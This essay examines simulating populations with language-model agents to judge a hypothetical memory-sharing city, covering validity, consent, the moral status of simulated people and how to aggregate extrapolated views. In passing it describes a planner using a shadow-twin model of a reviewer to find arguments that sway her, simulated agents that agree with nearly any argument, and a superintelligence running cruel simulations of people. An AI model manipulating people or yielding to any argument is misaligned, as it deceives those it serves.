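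The results also depend heavily on what the agents are asked. If a policy needed majority support to go ahead, all 20 would pass, so this test couldn't help choose among them. If most people had to expect a personal benefit, a policy supporting Indigenous leadership in AI would fail. Only 0.4% of its benefit ratings were in the upper half of the scale, although all of its valid support ratings were. The agents mostly explained that they wouldn't benefit because they were not Indigenous. Similarly, designers who ask Ana only how good the city is for her could miss her view that it would be wonderful for lonely people, or terrible for children.

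Support of 99.5% is hard to believe for any government programme. Das and colleagues cite a news article on how Canadians reacted to the strategy, headlined "No one asked for this". Angry comments don't measure national opinion, but they show that opposition exists, and the simulation contained almost none. The simulated opposition came disproportionately from the 48 personas who had never used a digital device, whereas real opponents presumably include many people who own phones. Those personas were 1.5% of the total but gave roughly 90 of the about 320 low support ratings.

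Das and colleagues leave comparing the agents' answers with real people's answers about the same policies to future work, so the study lacks the validation that matters most for an approval signal. They say that the ratings are not estimates of Canadian public opinion. They also warn that the persona descriptions stated each person's digital use, so the differences in the table may partly reflect GPT-5-mini's assumptions about people with that label. The underlying survey is real, but it covers people's skills and circumstances, not their opinions of these policies.

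Das and colleagues also had agents who had rated a policy low on all three questions discuss it with agents who had rated it high. Eleven of the 20 policies had no such pairs. In the 1,533 conversations about the other nine, the second speaker still opened by explicitly agreeing 91.6% of the time. The researchers had told agents to add new perspectives, which probably encouraged them to elaborate instead of argue.

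The researchers never asked the agents to rate the policies again, so nobody can tell how far they changed their minds. One statistical model, trained on the agents' earlier answers, estimated that support stayed the same for 98.4% of speakers, while another estimated 86.2%. A language model that assessed each speaker's overall stance in some of the conversations classified 69% as becoming more favourable. Both statistical models also classified every opening statement as supportive, including those from agents chosen for their low support. A designer who inferred approval from what simulated residents said to one another could therefore get very different answers depending on the method.

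The agents also judged descriptions of policies from their present position, without spending a simulated year taking the courses or looking for work afterwards. Their ratings are like Ana's original 30, collected from thousands of personas. Getting a proper hindsight verdict would mean combining this study's detailed questions with AgentSociety's shared environment, and dealing with the weaknesses of both.

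### Whether convincing people make a convincing society

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies that used language models to simulate groups and found that 15 relied on plausibility alone. Park and colleagues' Smallville simulation shows why that isn't enough. They asked 100 people to rank answers from different versions of the agents, along with answers written by people who had watched a replay of an agent's life and then played its role. The evaluators found the full AI version more believable than the human one. This is an achievement for the software, but the agents are fictional, so their answers can't be compared with a real person's. An AI answer can also be more believable than a human one without being more accurate, especially if it is more fluent and consistent.

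Comparing each agent with a real person would help, but accurate individuals don't necessarily add up to an accurate society. In the example with 100 residents, one small error was enough to change the outcome. The known errors are also systematic. Simulated people vary too little, so a simulator might give all 100 residents a threshold close to 50. It would get the average right, but nobody would go first, and the simulated residents would never share their painful memories. In the real city, a few unusually open people could have got everyone sharing.

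AgentSociety's study of polarization suggests that group behaviour can go wrong. Piao and colleagues had agents discuss gun control and exposed one group only to persuasive messages from the opposing side. In that group, 89% of the agents became more moderate and 11% switched sides, so apparently no agent kept its original view or became more extreme. They conclude that exposure to opposing views could reduce polarization, but a simpler explanation is that the agents give way to almost any argument, as Isabella did with the Shakespeare reading.

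Results can also depend on design details unrelated to the question. Klaus chose a different companion when the researchers switched reflection on, and in a larger simulation such choices would determine who becomes friends with whom. In Smallville, recency, importance and relevance count equally because the designers set all three weights to 1. The Canadian agents might have argued more if their instructions had not asked for new perspectives. A designer can justify each of these choices, but a simulation involves dozens like them, and few have been checked against how people behave. To address this sort of problem, *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) proposes conditions for valid research on simulated societies and checks published studies against them, including simulations of elections, rumours and financial markets.

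Defenders can fairly reply that older social simulations had similar problems and often reduced people's opinions to a single number, as Piao and colleagues point out, while generative agents can at least exchange reasons. These agents can also do things that nobody scripted. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents with scripted roles began volunteering to help one another and changed their behaviour when others criticized it. Similar behaviour in a simulated city could alert designers to a possibility they had overlooked. A simulation that has been compared with real trips during a hurricane has also passed a harder test than seeming plausible, though not a very hard one.

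Another reply is that simulations don't need to be accurate to be useful. One pair of simulated Canadians noted that payments for attending training might reduce a person's social assistance, and proposed a written eligibility check first. Others suggested paper forms and staffed phone lines for people who want to keep their health records out of research. Officials can check whether these problems are real without assuming anything about how many Canadians share them. Das and colleagues recommend this exploratory use but say simulations can't replace consulting the people affected.

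This seems right to me, but it supports using simulated societies to find objections much more than to grant approval. If a simulated resident complains that she can't take back a memory once she has shared it, a designer can check the plans to see whether she is right. The designer has no similar way to check a finding that 85% of simulated residents are happy, so that figure is useful only if the simulation is accurate.

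### What the simulation would make up about the city

There is real data relevant to some of what people would do in the memory-sharing city, because they already do similar things. The table separates these behaviors from the ones a simulation would have to invent.

| Behaviour | Real data that could inform it | What the simulation would invent |
|---|---|---|
| Commuting and shopping | Records of trips, like those in the hurricane study | Whether people still travel to see friends whose days they can remember |
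| Working and spending | Wage data, household surveys and basic income trials | Whether employers demand access to workers' memories, and what a memory sells for |
| Moving in and leaving | Migration records | Whether people can leave comfortably while former neighbours keep their memories |
| Telling secrets | Studies of friendship, gossip and social media | How much people share when listeners will remember it as vividly as their own lives |
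| Settling disputes | Court records and surveys of trust | Whether judges accept a shared memory as proof, and who may refuse to provide one |
| Living with someone else's memories | None | All of it |
| Growing up with other people's memories | None | All of it |

Even the first few rows are less reliable than they look. Real trip records come from people who have to meet to find out how a friend is doing. If that changes, it will affect where residents travel, which shops survive and what people pay to live in the centre. A simulation might accurately reproduce a present-day city's traffic and still get the traffic in this one badly wrong.

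Designers would write some of the inventions into the environment as rules, such as whether a resident can withdraw a memory or how much it costs to see one. The language model would fill in the rest from its training data about memory, privacy and closeness, which for shared memories is mostly fiction. The model might make the residents miserable simply because many stories about such technology end badly. Or it might make everyone get along because it was trained to be agreeable.

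Ana's score would depend heavily on the last two rows, because sharing memories is the whole point of the city. Designers can't fill those gaps with data, but they can find out how much the gaps matter by running the simulation under different assumptions. Suppose they vary the share of residents who open their painful memories and get these average scores from residents after ten years:

| Residents who open painful memories | Average score |
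|---|---|
| 5% | 71 |
| 25% | 66 |
| 60% | 48 |
| 95% | 35 |

The numbers are invented, but a pattern like this would be informative. The city needs 50 points, so it passes in the first two cases and fails in the others. A single run at 25% would not have shown that the decision depends on a figure the simulator can't supply.

Designers could then try to measure that figure in a small real experiment. A few hundred volunteers might share detailed diaries with their neighbours for several months, with the right to stop at any time. Reading a diary is very different from remembering someone else's life, but the experiment would show how many people open up and how much they wait for others to go first. If between 10% and 30% of volunteers shared painful entries, designers would have some reason to take the passing scores seriously. If the figure was around 50%, they could not use the simulation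 to decide whether the city should go ahead.

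## Consent of the people modelled and moral status of the simulations

Volunteers in a diary-sharing experiment would agree to take part and could stop at any time, but designers could simulate Ana without her agreement. If she has left enough writing behind, they could model her, run the model through ten years in the memory-sharing city, and count the score it gives the city as hers, all without telling her. As simulators become more accurate, people will put more weight on that score, and it will become more reasonable to ask whether anything bad could happen to the simulated Ana.

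### Modelling people without asking them

Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Digital Twins*, imagine a patient called Diego whose clinic tests treatments on a model of his mind before giving them to him. Diego may have agreed to let the clinic use his data without realizing that it would simulate his reactions. The paper therefore proposes requiring separate permission for collecting someone's data, modelling them, simulating them, and each further use. Ana could then let designers predict her opinion of a new bus route but not how ten years of other people's memories would change her.

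A shadow twin is a model of a person built without their knowledge, which someone could assemble from purchased data or workplace records. It would be useful to a planner seeking a reviewer's approval, because the planner could use a model that predicts what she would accept to find which arguments work on her when she is tired. This danger increases with the model's accuracy.

Researchers already simulate people who haven't explicitly agreed to it. *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (2025) and *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) both trained models on posts and replies from X. The 2025 paper argues that nobody can prove a simulation realistic without data from real people. That seems right, but researchers can collect such data with consent. The researchers who simulated 1,052 Americans recruited and interviewed them.

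Asking for consent can bias the result. People who refuse to be modelled may care more about privacy, and so dislike this city more. Suppose 60% of reviewers consent and would give the city an average score of 60, while the other 40% refuse and would give it an average of 25. The average across all reviewers is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 25 = 46, so the city should fail, but it would pass if only those who consented were simulated. Designers could reduce this bias by asking those who refuse to score the city themselves and including their scores.

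### Three preconditions

*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) proposes three conditions for using simulated populations in important decisions.

*Simulations of marginalized groups should not be treated as neutral.* Past data partly reflect discriminatory policies, so even a model that fits them well can make an injustice look like a technical finding. For example, undocumented migrants may rarely complain to the police, and a simulator trained on police records might predict that they wouldn't mind sharing memories of how they entered the country. Luo and colleagues want developers to produce calibration data with the group concerned, check the model against members' own reports, and disclose what the model can't capture. If developers can't do this, they should leave the group out and say so prominently. Designers would then have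 to consult its members directly, because the simulation would omit their objections.

Modellers should not simulate populations without their participation. The people modelled should help choose the scenarios, outcomes and behavioural assumptions before anyone builds the model, not just comment on finished results. Ana and her neighbours, for example, might insist that the simulation measure loneliness, or include residents who want to take a memory back. Participants should later get a plain-language account of the results and a formal chance to contest them.

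No one should run these simulations without accountability, so the official record should name who commissioned the simulation, chose its scenarios and validated it. The commissioning party should not control the validation, and affected people need a formal way to challenge how officials use the results. Otherwise the developer, the commissioner and the policymaker can blame one another. For the city, someone would have to answer for choosing ten years and the 50-point threshold.

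Luo and colleagues also count any divergence between a model's outputs and a community's own reports as a failure of the model. The rule is sensible for simulations of how people live now, but not for hindsight verdicts. The 85 is supposed to differ from Ana's 30, and no community can report on ten years in a city that doesn't exist. Designers could apply the rule to the simulator's account of Ana today, which would catch some errors but leave the predicted change untested.

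### Overruling a wiser self

A right to contest a simulation also does little if people don't use it. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, studied a public website where AI agents interview people and then debate on their behalf. Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has submitted, and a weekly email prompts them to check. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions through the site, only 8 had revised one.

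This doesn't show that the other 83 were happy with what their agents wrote. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same phrase. Suppose the reviewers' reflective selves give the city an average of 55, while the real reviewers would give it 30. If 9% of the reviewers replace the simulated score with their own, the average falls only to about 53, and the city passes. More than 20% would have to replace their scores for the city to fail. People would probably pay more attention to a city than to an online debate, but the default scores could still decide the result.

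Low and colleagues' site can't distinguish a user who is correcting her agent from one who has changed her mind. Ana might also accept that her reflective self would give the city 55 and still refuse to have that rating counted as her view. She would then be disputing the simulation's authority, and better evidence of its accuracy wouldn't settle that dispute.

Medical practice supports a reviewer's right to refuse. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that an adult's own wishes guide her care for as long as she can decide. Isaiah Berlin gave a political reason for caution in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. He argued that the idea of positive freedom, roughly being master of your own life, has served as an excuse for controlling people, because rulers can claim to know what someone's truer self wants and then ignore what she says.

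The simulator could even give people a reason to dismiss Ana's refusal before she makes it. Bonagiri and colleagues worry that Diego's therapist will treat his disagreement with the model as a symptom the model predicted. Similarly, if the simulator predicts that Ana will reject the 55 out of fear of the unfamiliar, her rejection will look like evidence that the simulator models her accurately, and nothing she says could count against it.

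However, a right to overrule the simulation has the same drawback as requiring both selves to agree, because it gives the present Ana a veto over unfamiliar worlds. People also sometimes sensibly limit their own later choices, as when someone gives a friend her car keys before a party. And the city affects other people, so Ana's refusal could deprive them of something valuable.

These are good reasons to let Ana bind herself in advance if she wants to, but weak reasons to bind her without asking. The woman at the party chose the arrangement while sober and knows what being drunk is like. The effect on others doesn't require overriding Ana's opinion either. In a collective decision, overruling her simulation would only replace the 55 with her 30, and the others' opinions would still count.

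*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports a useful suggestion from commentators that people approve or edit an AI's predictions of their medical wishes while they still can. Ana could likewise read her reflective self's reasons before its score of 55 was counted. She might find them convincing and raise her own score.

If designers override Ana anyway, they should be clear about their grounds. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* distinguishes deciding as a patient would have decided from deciding what is best for the patient. A reflective verdict blurs the two because designers present it as Ana's own choice but trust it mainly as a guide to what is good for her. Overruling her for her own good might occasionally be justified, but saying that she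 had agreed would be misleading.

### Whether a simulated person could be harmed

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that an AI could do great harm without affecting anything outside its own computer. *On mindcrime* (Thomas, 2017) explains that a superintelligence might simulate people to learn about their psychology and put them through cruel experiments, much faster than any human could. Bostrom called this mind crime. The LessWrong entry adds that the AI might discard the simulated people after testing them.

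An AI could create a simulated person without anyone intending it. Arbital's *Mindcrime* compares models of people to models of an aeroplane. A rough model needs only the plane's shape, mass and engine power, but a more accurate one also simulates the air flowing over its wings. As the predictions improve, the calculations look more like a detailed simulation of the plane flying. Similarly, the model that best predicts a human being might reproduce so much of human thinking that it is itself a person.

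This is a particular problem when testing proposed worlds, because a system has to simulate bad worlds to screen them out. If it predicts Ana's misery by reproducing what would go on in her mind, it may create someone who is miserable.

Suppose a planner proposes 10,000 cities, the simulator runs 1,000 residents through ten years of each, and a tenth of the cities are miserable. That makes 10 million years of simulated misery, the same total as a million real people living in one miserable city for ten years. So if simulated people certainly suffer as real ones do, the screening could cause as much misery as the disaster it prevents. If there is only a 1% chance that they do, the expected harm is 100,000 years, and screening looks worthwhile unless there is a less harmful way to do it. Many useful checks on a verdict, such as moving Ana back to her old town or varying how many residents share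 painful memories, add simulated lives.

The real Ana's consent wouldn't settle whether it is acceptable to simulate her. *The Interests of Digital Minds* points out that if you let someone kick your dog, he hasn't wronged you, but he has still harmed the dog. Unlike the dog, a simulated Ana might remember agreeing, but she couldn't withdraw unless the designers gave her a way to.

The people running the simulation could let the simulated reviewer end it whenever she liked and count that as a low score, which might lose little information. Telling her that she is in a simulation would lose more. If she knew her neighbours weren't real, she might stop worrying about what they think, and her score would no longer reflect what living in the proposed city is like.

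### What would have to be true

A simulated Ana can suffer only if computation can produce experience. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that it can, using a well-known thought experiment. Surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job, while she looks at a red apple. If her experience changed, say from red to green, the surgeons could switch back and forth between two nearby stages and make the colour flicker. But because the chips do the same job as the neurons, she would still insist that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it implausible that someone could fail to notice the flicker, so he concludes that the all-chip brain would have the same experiences as the original.

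John Searle objected in 1980 that a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. One reply is that a simulated calculation is a calculation, and that experience may be more like calculating than like rain. Philosophers still disagree about this.

Chalmers's argument also requires a simulation that closely copies the workings of a brain, and a language model playing Ana does nothing like that. It may write "I can't bear it here" because people in books write such things, even if nothing inside it resembles despair. A simulator could match all of Ana's questionnaire answers by using shortcuts, so high fidelity on questionnaires doesn't show that anyone is suffering.

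If a language model simulated a thousand miserable residents, it isn't clear whether there would be a thousand sufferers, one or none. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, to compare the characters a model plays. When the model role-played someone, it kept a substantial core of the features associated with its usual assistant persona, but characters in stories it wrote lacked that core. According to the paper, this doesn't establish whether a role-played character is the assistant in another form or a distinct speaker, or whether the two would share any experience.

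Some researchers think an AI could matter morally without feeling anything. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that welfare doesn't require consciousness. *Artificial Persons* (2026) cites similar views, including Ladak's conclusion that sufficiently complex preferences and goals may be enough for moral standing. It argues that considering only sentience, the capacity to feel, could overlook the strongest basis for an AI's moral status. If these views are right, a simulated resident who wants to leave the city and can't might be wronged even if she feels nothing. This concern would apply more to generative agents with memories and plans than to a model that only fills in questionnaires.

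This view may attribute welfare to too many things. *AI Wellbeing* considers a novelist who works out all her characters' beliefs and desires, and the world they live in. If these characters can't have welfare, it is hard to explain why agents in a virtual world could. Some readers will take this as a reason to require consciousness for welfare, but designers who rely on that requirement are relying on a disputed claim.

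### Reasoning about people without running them

One proposed way to avoid the ethical problems of simulating people is for the simulator to reason about them abstractly. According to a discussion on the Alignment Forum, an efficient model might use a probability distribution over many possible people without representing any specific person in full. For example, it could estimate that 30% of people who value privacy would leave the city within a year.

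How much fidelity this loses depends on the question. A simulator can work out how many of the 100 residents in the earlier example would share painful memories from the number of people with each threshold, without simulating anyone's inner life. But that calculation can't show what it is like for Ana to recall her neighbour's worst week, or how she would feel about it ten years later, which is what the 85 was supposed to measure. Christiano's abstract reasoning about a hypothetical deliberator is similarly unhelpful in close cases.

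Designers could combine the two methods, using an abstract model to reject obviously bad worlds and simulating only the rest in detail. An abstract model can predict that people would hate a city with too little food without simulating their hunger. If it rejected 95% of the 1,000 miserable cities, the simulated misery would fall from 10 million years to 500,000. The 50 it missed would be cities that look fine in outline but are miserable to live in, and finding those is the main reason to run detailed simulations.

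Stopping a run when its residents become miserable would reduce the harm further. If designers stopped each of those 50 runs after a month instead of ten years, about 4,200 years of misery would remain. But stopping early would also rule out cities where people are homesick at first and happy later, so hindsight verdicts would lose some of their advantage over first impressions.

Asking a simulator to reason abstractly about people does not guarantee that it won't create a conscious being either. According to the same Alignment Forum discussion, creating one may not require an exact simulation of any particular human. A simulator rewarded only for accurate predictions may also learn to model people in detail, even if its developers asked it to reason abstractly. The developers would need to look inside it to find out, and there is no agreed test for distinguishing a detailed prediction of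 suffering from actual suffering.

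## Whose extrapolated judgment counts

Suppose Ana has agreed to let designers simulate her, the simulator predicts her accurately, and running it hurts nobody. The designers still have only Ana's opinion of a city that would affect many other people. They need to know whose other opinions to collect and what to do when those opinions conflict.

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides this problem into three decisions:

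- Standing: whose views count.
- Measurement: how to find out what each of them thinks.
- Aggregation: how to combine their views into one.

An AI that follows society's combined views appeals to many people because its designers don't seem to be imposing their own. Baum thinks they still do to some extent, because society has no single combined view, and different answers to the three questions can produce very different ones. Designers can't leave those answers to the AI, because it would have to consult somebody, in some particular way, to find them. Similarly, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) also expresses doubt that social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual views into collective decisions, can settle who should have standing.

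### Who gets a say

The people or other beings with standing make up the extrapolation base. Designers could choose among at least six.

| Extrapolation base | Reason to choose it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A panel of reviewers | Designers can interview them and check the simulations against them | Whoever picks the panel can influence the result |
| All living people | Nobody has to prove that they qualify | Most of them will never go near the city |
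| The people affected | They bear the consequences | The plan itself determines who they are |
| Future people | They may vastly outnumber the living | Which of them will exist depends on the decision |
| Animals | Many of them can suffer | Nobody knows how to idealize a cow |
| Digital minds | Some may become as sophisticated as humans | Their owners can copy them without limit |

Consulting only a narrow group can do harm even in everyday technology. Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns to drive from its passengers, who may want to go fast while everyone else puts up with the pollution. A panel of people who want to move to Ana's city would have the same defect if the city took water or workers from nearby towns.

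Yudkowsky chose all living humans as the base for coherent extrapolated volition, mainly because the programmers are ordinary people who "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". He imagines someone called Dennis who claims that fairness requires Dennis to own the world. A selfish listener might like to make the same claim for herself, but she can't count on the programmers choosing her, so her best advice to them is to ignore all such arguments. Everyone alive is also a relatively easy base to agree on, since any group left out of a narrower one would have reason to resist it.

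He also had reasons for including only living people. He expected future people to matter far more in total, because there could be trillions of them, but he thought some of the key decisions rightfully belong to the people from whom that future will grow. And he expected extrapolation to widen people's concern. He lists keeping chimpanzees in cages among the modern practices that might one day horrify us. If he is right, a base of only humans could still protect chimpanzees.

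The claim that only humans count has the same form as Dennis's argument, except that it favors a species instead of a person. The philosopher Adrià Moret argues for a wider base in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (2023). He proposes sentientist coherent extrapolated volition, which would directly take into account the interests of all sentient beings, including animals and any digital minds that can feel. He worries mainly that a superintelligence guided only by what humans want could cause suffering on an astronomical scale. If people's extrapolated values gave animals little weight, nothing in a human-only procedure would correct this.

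Baum gives a smaller example of the same danger. Robots that learn their values only from people could take over factory farms and treat livestock as they are treated now, or worse, since the robots would replace farmhands who had some sympathy for the animals. Robots that also learned from the livestock might find kinder methods that produced as much food, though in the extreme case they might decide to set the animals free.

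A cow can't reflect on its values, and making it intelligent enough to do so would change it almost entirely. Somebody would have to act as its proxy, as Baum suggests for beings that can't answer questions, and the proxy would be a human or an AI built by humans. This doesn't necessarily make Moret's base a human one, because asking a person what would be good for a cow is different from asking what she wants done with cows. A farmer might answer the two questions very differently. Designers can therefore give animals some standing without claiming to know what a reflective cow would think, but they would still have to decide how much weight to give a cow's proxy relative to Ana.

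Numbers cause more trouble with digital minds. Suppose that a million people would give the city an average score of 30, and a company's AI would give it 90. If the AI has standing and the company runs four million copies, the average becomes

(1 × 30 + 4 × 90) / 5 = 78,

and the city passes easily. Excluding the AIs because they would outvote everyone else is not clearly fair either, and Baum compares it to the white minority disenfranchising the black majority in South Africa. Designers could give all copies of one AI a single vote between them. But copies that lead different lives will come to disagree, and someone would have to say when a copy has become a separate voter. Baum also cites Roman Yampolskiy's proposal not to build AIs that would deserve standing at all. This avoids the problem, at the price of whatever those AIs could have done for people.

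### Judges who exist only if the plan goes ahead

Each possible world would produce residents who favor it, so the designers' choice of which future residents to include will probably decide the result. Suppose the million people alive today would score the city at 35 after reflection, and three million children born there over the next century would score it at 90. Including those children gives an average of about 76. If nobody builds the city, a different three million children will be born in ordinary towns, and they might score the city at only 30. Including them instead gives an average of about 31.

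This is Harman's problem of later gladness on the scale of a population. A planner seeking simulated approval might only need to plan for more births. Baum warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024) that people could bias an AI by changing who makes up society, for example through fertility policy or even genocide.

One answer is to count only people who will exist whatever happens. This keeps the group fixed, but it doesn't protect the city's children, because their judgment wouldn't count even if they would all be miserable.

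Designers could instead let these children block the city if they are miserable there, but not vote for it if they are glad. This rule resembles a view of David Benatar's, which Baum discusses, that bringing people into existence can harm them but that benefiting them in this way isn't good. Benatar concludes that people should stop having children. In a city of three million, somebody will always wish they had never been born, so if a single resident's objection were enough, the rule would block every world with a next generation. It would have to require serious objections from some minimum share of residents.

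Even that rule fails if a planner can choose what the residents are like. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, points out that people could design digital minds that never complain and truly enjoy a form of servitude that might still be bad. A survey of such minds would find no objections, so the planner needs judges from outside the plan who can examine how the residents came to be content.

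Leaving out possible people also creates a bias. Baum cites a poll in which a majority of Americans opposed a range of technologies for enhancing humans. If humanity's extrapolated wish were to stay human, enhanced "posthumans" might never exist unless designers had given them standing in advance. I'm not persuaded that they should have standing, because the same argument would apply to any imaginable being. But extrapolating only from living people will tend to favour worlds whose inhabitants resemble them, which biases the process against the unfamiliar worlds that simulation was supposed to help evaluate.

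### Whose idea of a good judge

Finding out what people think now is already difficult. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns her values by watching her drive will speed, while one that asks her how people ought to drive will save energy. Either could be considered her real view. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future. The estimated rates ran from −6%, meaning people care more about later gains than present ones, to infinity, meaning they care only about the present. Much of the difference seems to come from how the researchers measured the rates.

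An idealization procedure is another way of measuring, and it isn't neutral between ways of life. Ruth, an invented neighbour of Ana's, believes that scripture and the elders of her community have authority over how she should live. The designers' usual procedure would give her a century of study, free from social pressure, with the best arguments on every side. Ruth would already object to this, because it treats revelation as one hypothesis among many and her loyalty to the elders as a source of bias. If the reflective Ruth has lost her faith after this study and rates the city 80, the real Ruth will say that the designers consulted somebody else.

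Limiting the procedure to true facts would not make it neutral. Whether God has spoken to anyone is a question of fact, so correcting Ruth's false beliefs requires taking a position on it. The procedure can also conflict with loyalty. A son may think that a good son doesn't compare his parents' way of life with the alternatives as if he were choosing a flat. An idealized version of him who makes that comparison has given up part of what he valued before reaching any conclusion.

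To avoid this, designers could let each person's own standards set the procedure. Ruth's reflection would go through scripture and her elders, and Ana's through books and arguments with friends. Coherent extrapolated volition has a similar clause, which extrapolates people as they wish to be extrapolated. I find this attractive because no tradition has to accept another's idea of a good judge. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect many people to want something like it. They suggest people might accept only reflection that can't depart from a favoured starting point, such as a religion or environmentalism, and that many would see a freely reflecting version of themselves as an alien.

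But the choice of procedure also affects other people, because it changes how much influence each person has. Suppose 100 reviewers start by scoring the city at 30. Half choose a procedure that can't change their minds, and the other half choose an open one and end up at 60. The average is 45, so the city fails, although everyone who was willing to reconsider came to support it. Yudkowsky's rules could make the imbalance worse, because they give more weight to wishes that people hold strongly, without contradicting themselves, and as part of a settled philosophy. A person whose procedure leaves her with doubts would count for less than one whose procedure prevents them.

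A partial remedy is to require every procedure to include plain facts about the proposed world, such as whether residents can keep a memory private, and leave the rest to each person. Ruth could accept that without risking her faith. It would correct mistakes about the city, which are the easiest to justify correcting, though Ruth and Ana may never agree about anything deeper.

Designers must also choose whether the idealized reviewers reflect alone or together. Yudkowsky chose to have them reflect together, partly because he thought social forces would help make people nicer. Baum replies that groups are prone to groupthink and to favouring their own members, and that individuals working mostly alone produced much of the best moral philosophy. He also isn't sure that reflection improves people's values, and cites Benatar as someone whose careful thought led him to a worse view than common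 sense would have. One could answer that Benatar might be right. Baum's example assumes that he is wrong, and anyone who judges reflection by whether its conclusions seem right is, to that extent, not relying on reflection to decide what is right.

### Three worlds and five rules

Suppose the designers have chosen a base and a procedure, and a planner has proposed three worlds. World A is the memory-sharing city. In world B, people can lend a friend one memory at a time. World C bans the technology. After reflection, the population divides into three groups, with the invented scores below.

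| Share of population | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 90 | 60 | 10 |
| 35% | 10 | 60 | 90 |
| 20% | 50 | 80 | 30 |

The next table applies five common rules to the same scores.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most first choices (plurality) | 45% | 20% | 35% | A |
| Highest mean score | 54 | 64 | 42 | B |
| Wins every pairwise vote | Loses to B, 45 to 55 | Beats A and C | Loses to B, 35 to 65 | B |
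| Best score from the worst-off group | 10 | 60 | 10 | B |
| At least 70 from every group | Fails | Fails | Fails | None |

The mean for B, for example, is 0.45 × 60 + 0.35 × 60 + 0.20 × 80 = 64.

Plurality uses only each person's favourite, so it doesn't require anyone to compare Ana's points with Ruth's. It also ignores that 55% of people prefer B to A. If the planner withdrew C, the 35% who had chosen it would switch to B, and B would beat A by 55 to 45. The choice between two worlds depends on whether a third is on the list, which is a serious weakness if the planner writes the list.

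The pairwise rule uses each person's whole ranking without comparing points between people. It gives a clear answer here, but it doesn't always. If a third of people rank the worlds A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a limit on all rules that combine individual rankings into a group ranking, not only this one. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) explains that he required a rule to work for any set of individual rankings, to produce a complete and consistent group ranking, and to rank A against B using only people's preferences between A and B. With three or more options, any rule that meets these conditions and respects unanimous preferences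 makes one person a dictator.

Scores can avoid this problem because they contain more information than rankings, but only if they are comparable between people. Averaging them requires that a ten-point difference matter equally whoever reports it. People don't need to start from the same zero, since adding 20 points to all of Ruth's scores would raise all three worlds' averages equally. But suppose the 45% are restrained people who use fewer points to express the same strength of feeling. If each of their points should count for more than about 1.74 of anyone else's, A overtakes B.

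The worst-off rule has the opposite requirement. A 60 from one group must describe as good a life as a 60 from another, but how much ten points are worth doesn't matter. The result also depends on how the designers divide people into groups. Suppose that one person in a hundred, all within the 20% group, would score B at only 5 while that group still averages 80. If the designers put those people in their own group, B's lowest score becomes 5, and it loses to A and C. Baum points to similar effects in elections, where the way officials draw districts can decide who wins.

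The rule requiring 70 from everyone also has to compare levels, and it assumes that rejecting all three worlds is safe, which the scores don't show. If all three groups would rate their present lives at 20, refusing B would leave each of them at least 40 points worse off than accepting it. Lowering the requirement to 50 would let B through, so the result depends mostly on a number that the designers picked.

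A simulator might help put reviewers on a common scale. Designers could ask every simulated reviewer to rate the same few reference lives, such as an ordinary year in a quiet town and a year of chronic pain, then adjust each reviewer's other scores so that the reference ratings match. That would correct for reviewers who mark harshly, but it wouldn't help much if two reviewers really disagree about how bad the year of pain is.

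Some people also refuse to trade certain values for anything. A member of the 35% may believe that nobody should enter another person's mind, whatever the benefits, and a score of 10 doesn't express that. Baum notes that an AI trying to measure such views might find infinitely strong ones on both sides of a question. Capping everyone's scores makes the calculation possible but misrepresents the people who hold these values.

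*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites Baum's earlier argument that choosing an aggregation rule is unavoidably a moral choice. It also discusses partially ordered objectives, which leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. Here, a designer could rank B above A only if several rules agreed, and otherwise refer the choice to people. B wins under three rules with quite different assumptions, which is a better reason to choose it than winning under only one. But I chose B's scores in the 60s and 80s myself, and real disagreements may not include such a convenient compromise.

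### Whether reflection brings people together

The choice of rule would matter less if everyone reached similar scores after enough reflection. Coherent extrapolated volition is designed for partial agreement, since the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky says a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so agreement isn't a majority vote. He would also require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. With the invented scores, the AI would probably rule out A and C, each of which a large group scores at 10, and it might still not build B, which 80% of people only moderately like.

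In the same essay he had second thoughts about starting with this rule. If people must compromise on everything, that includes whether to keep compromising, so they could be stuck with the programmers' first attempt. He therefore wanted people to be able to rewrite the procedure completely if they agreed strongly enough. This would make a bad start easier to fix, but the minority would lose whatever protection the original rule gave them.

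There are decent reasons to hope for agreement. Nearly everyone values health, wealth and some control over their own life, many political disputes are partly about facts, and attitudes to slavery and to women have improved in much of the world. AI advisers could correct factual errors and point out bad reasoning.

MacAskill and Moorhouse find these reasons weak. People with very different ideals agree about health because it helps with almost any ideal. Once everyone is healthy and rich, they will have to decide what to do with their health and wealth. Someone who cares only about pleasure might then want a life of undifferentiated bliss, which someone who cares about satisfying preferences could regard as having almost no value, even though the two had long agreed on supporting hospitals.

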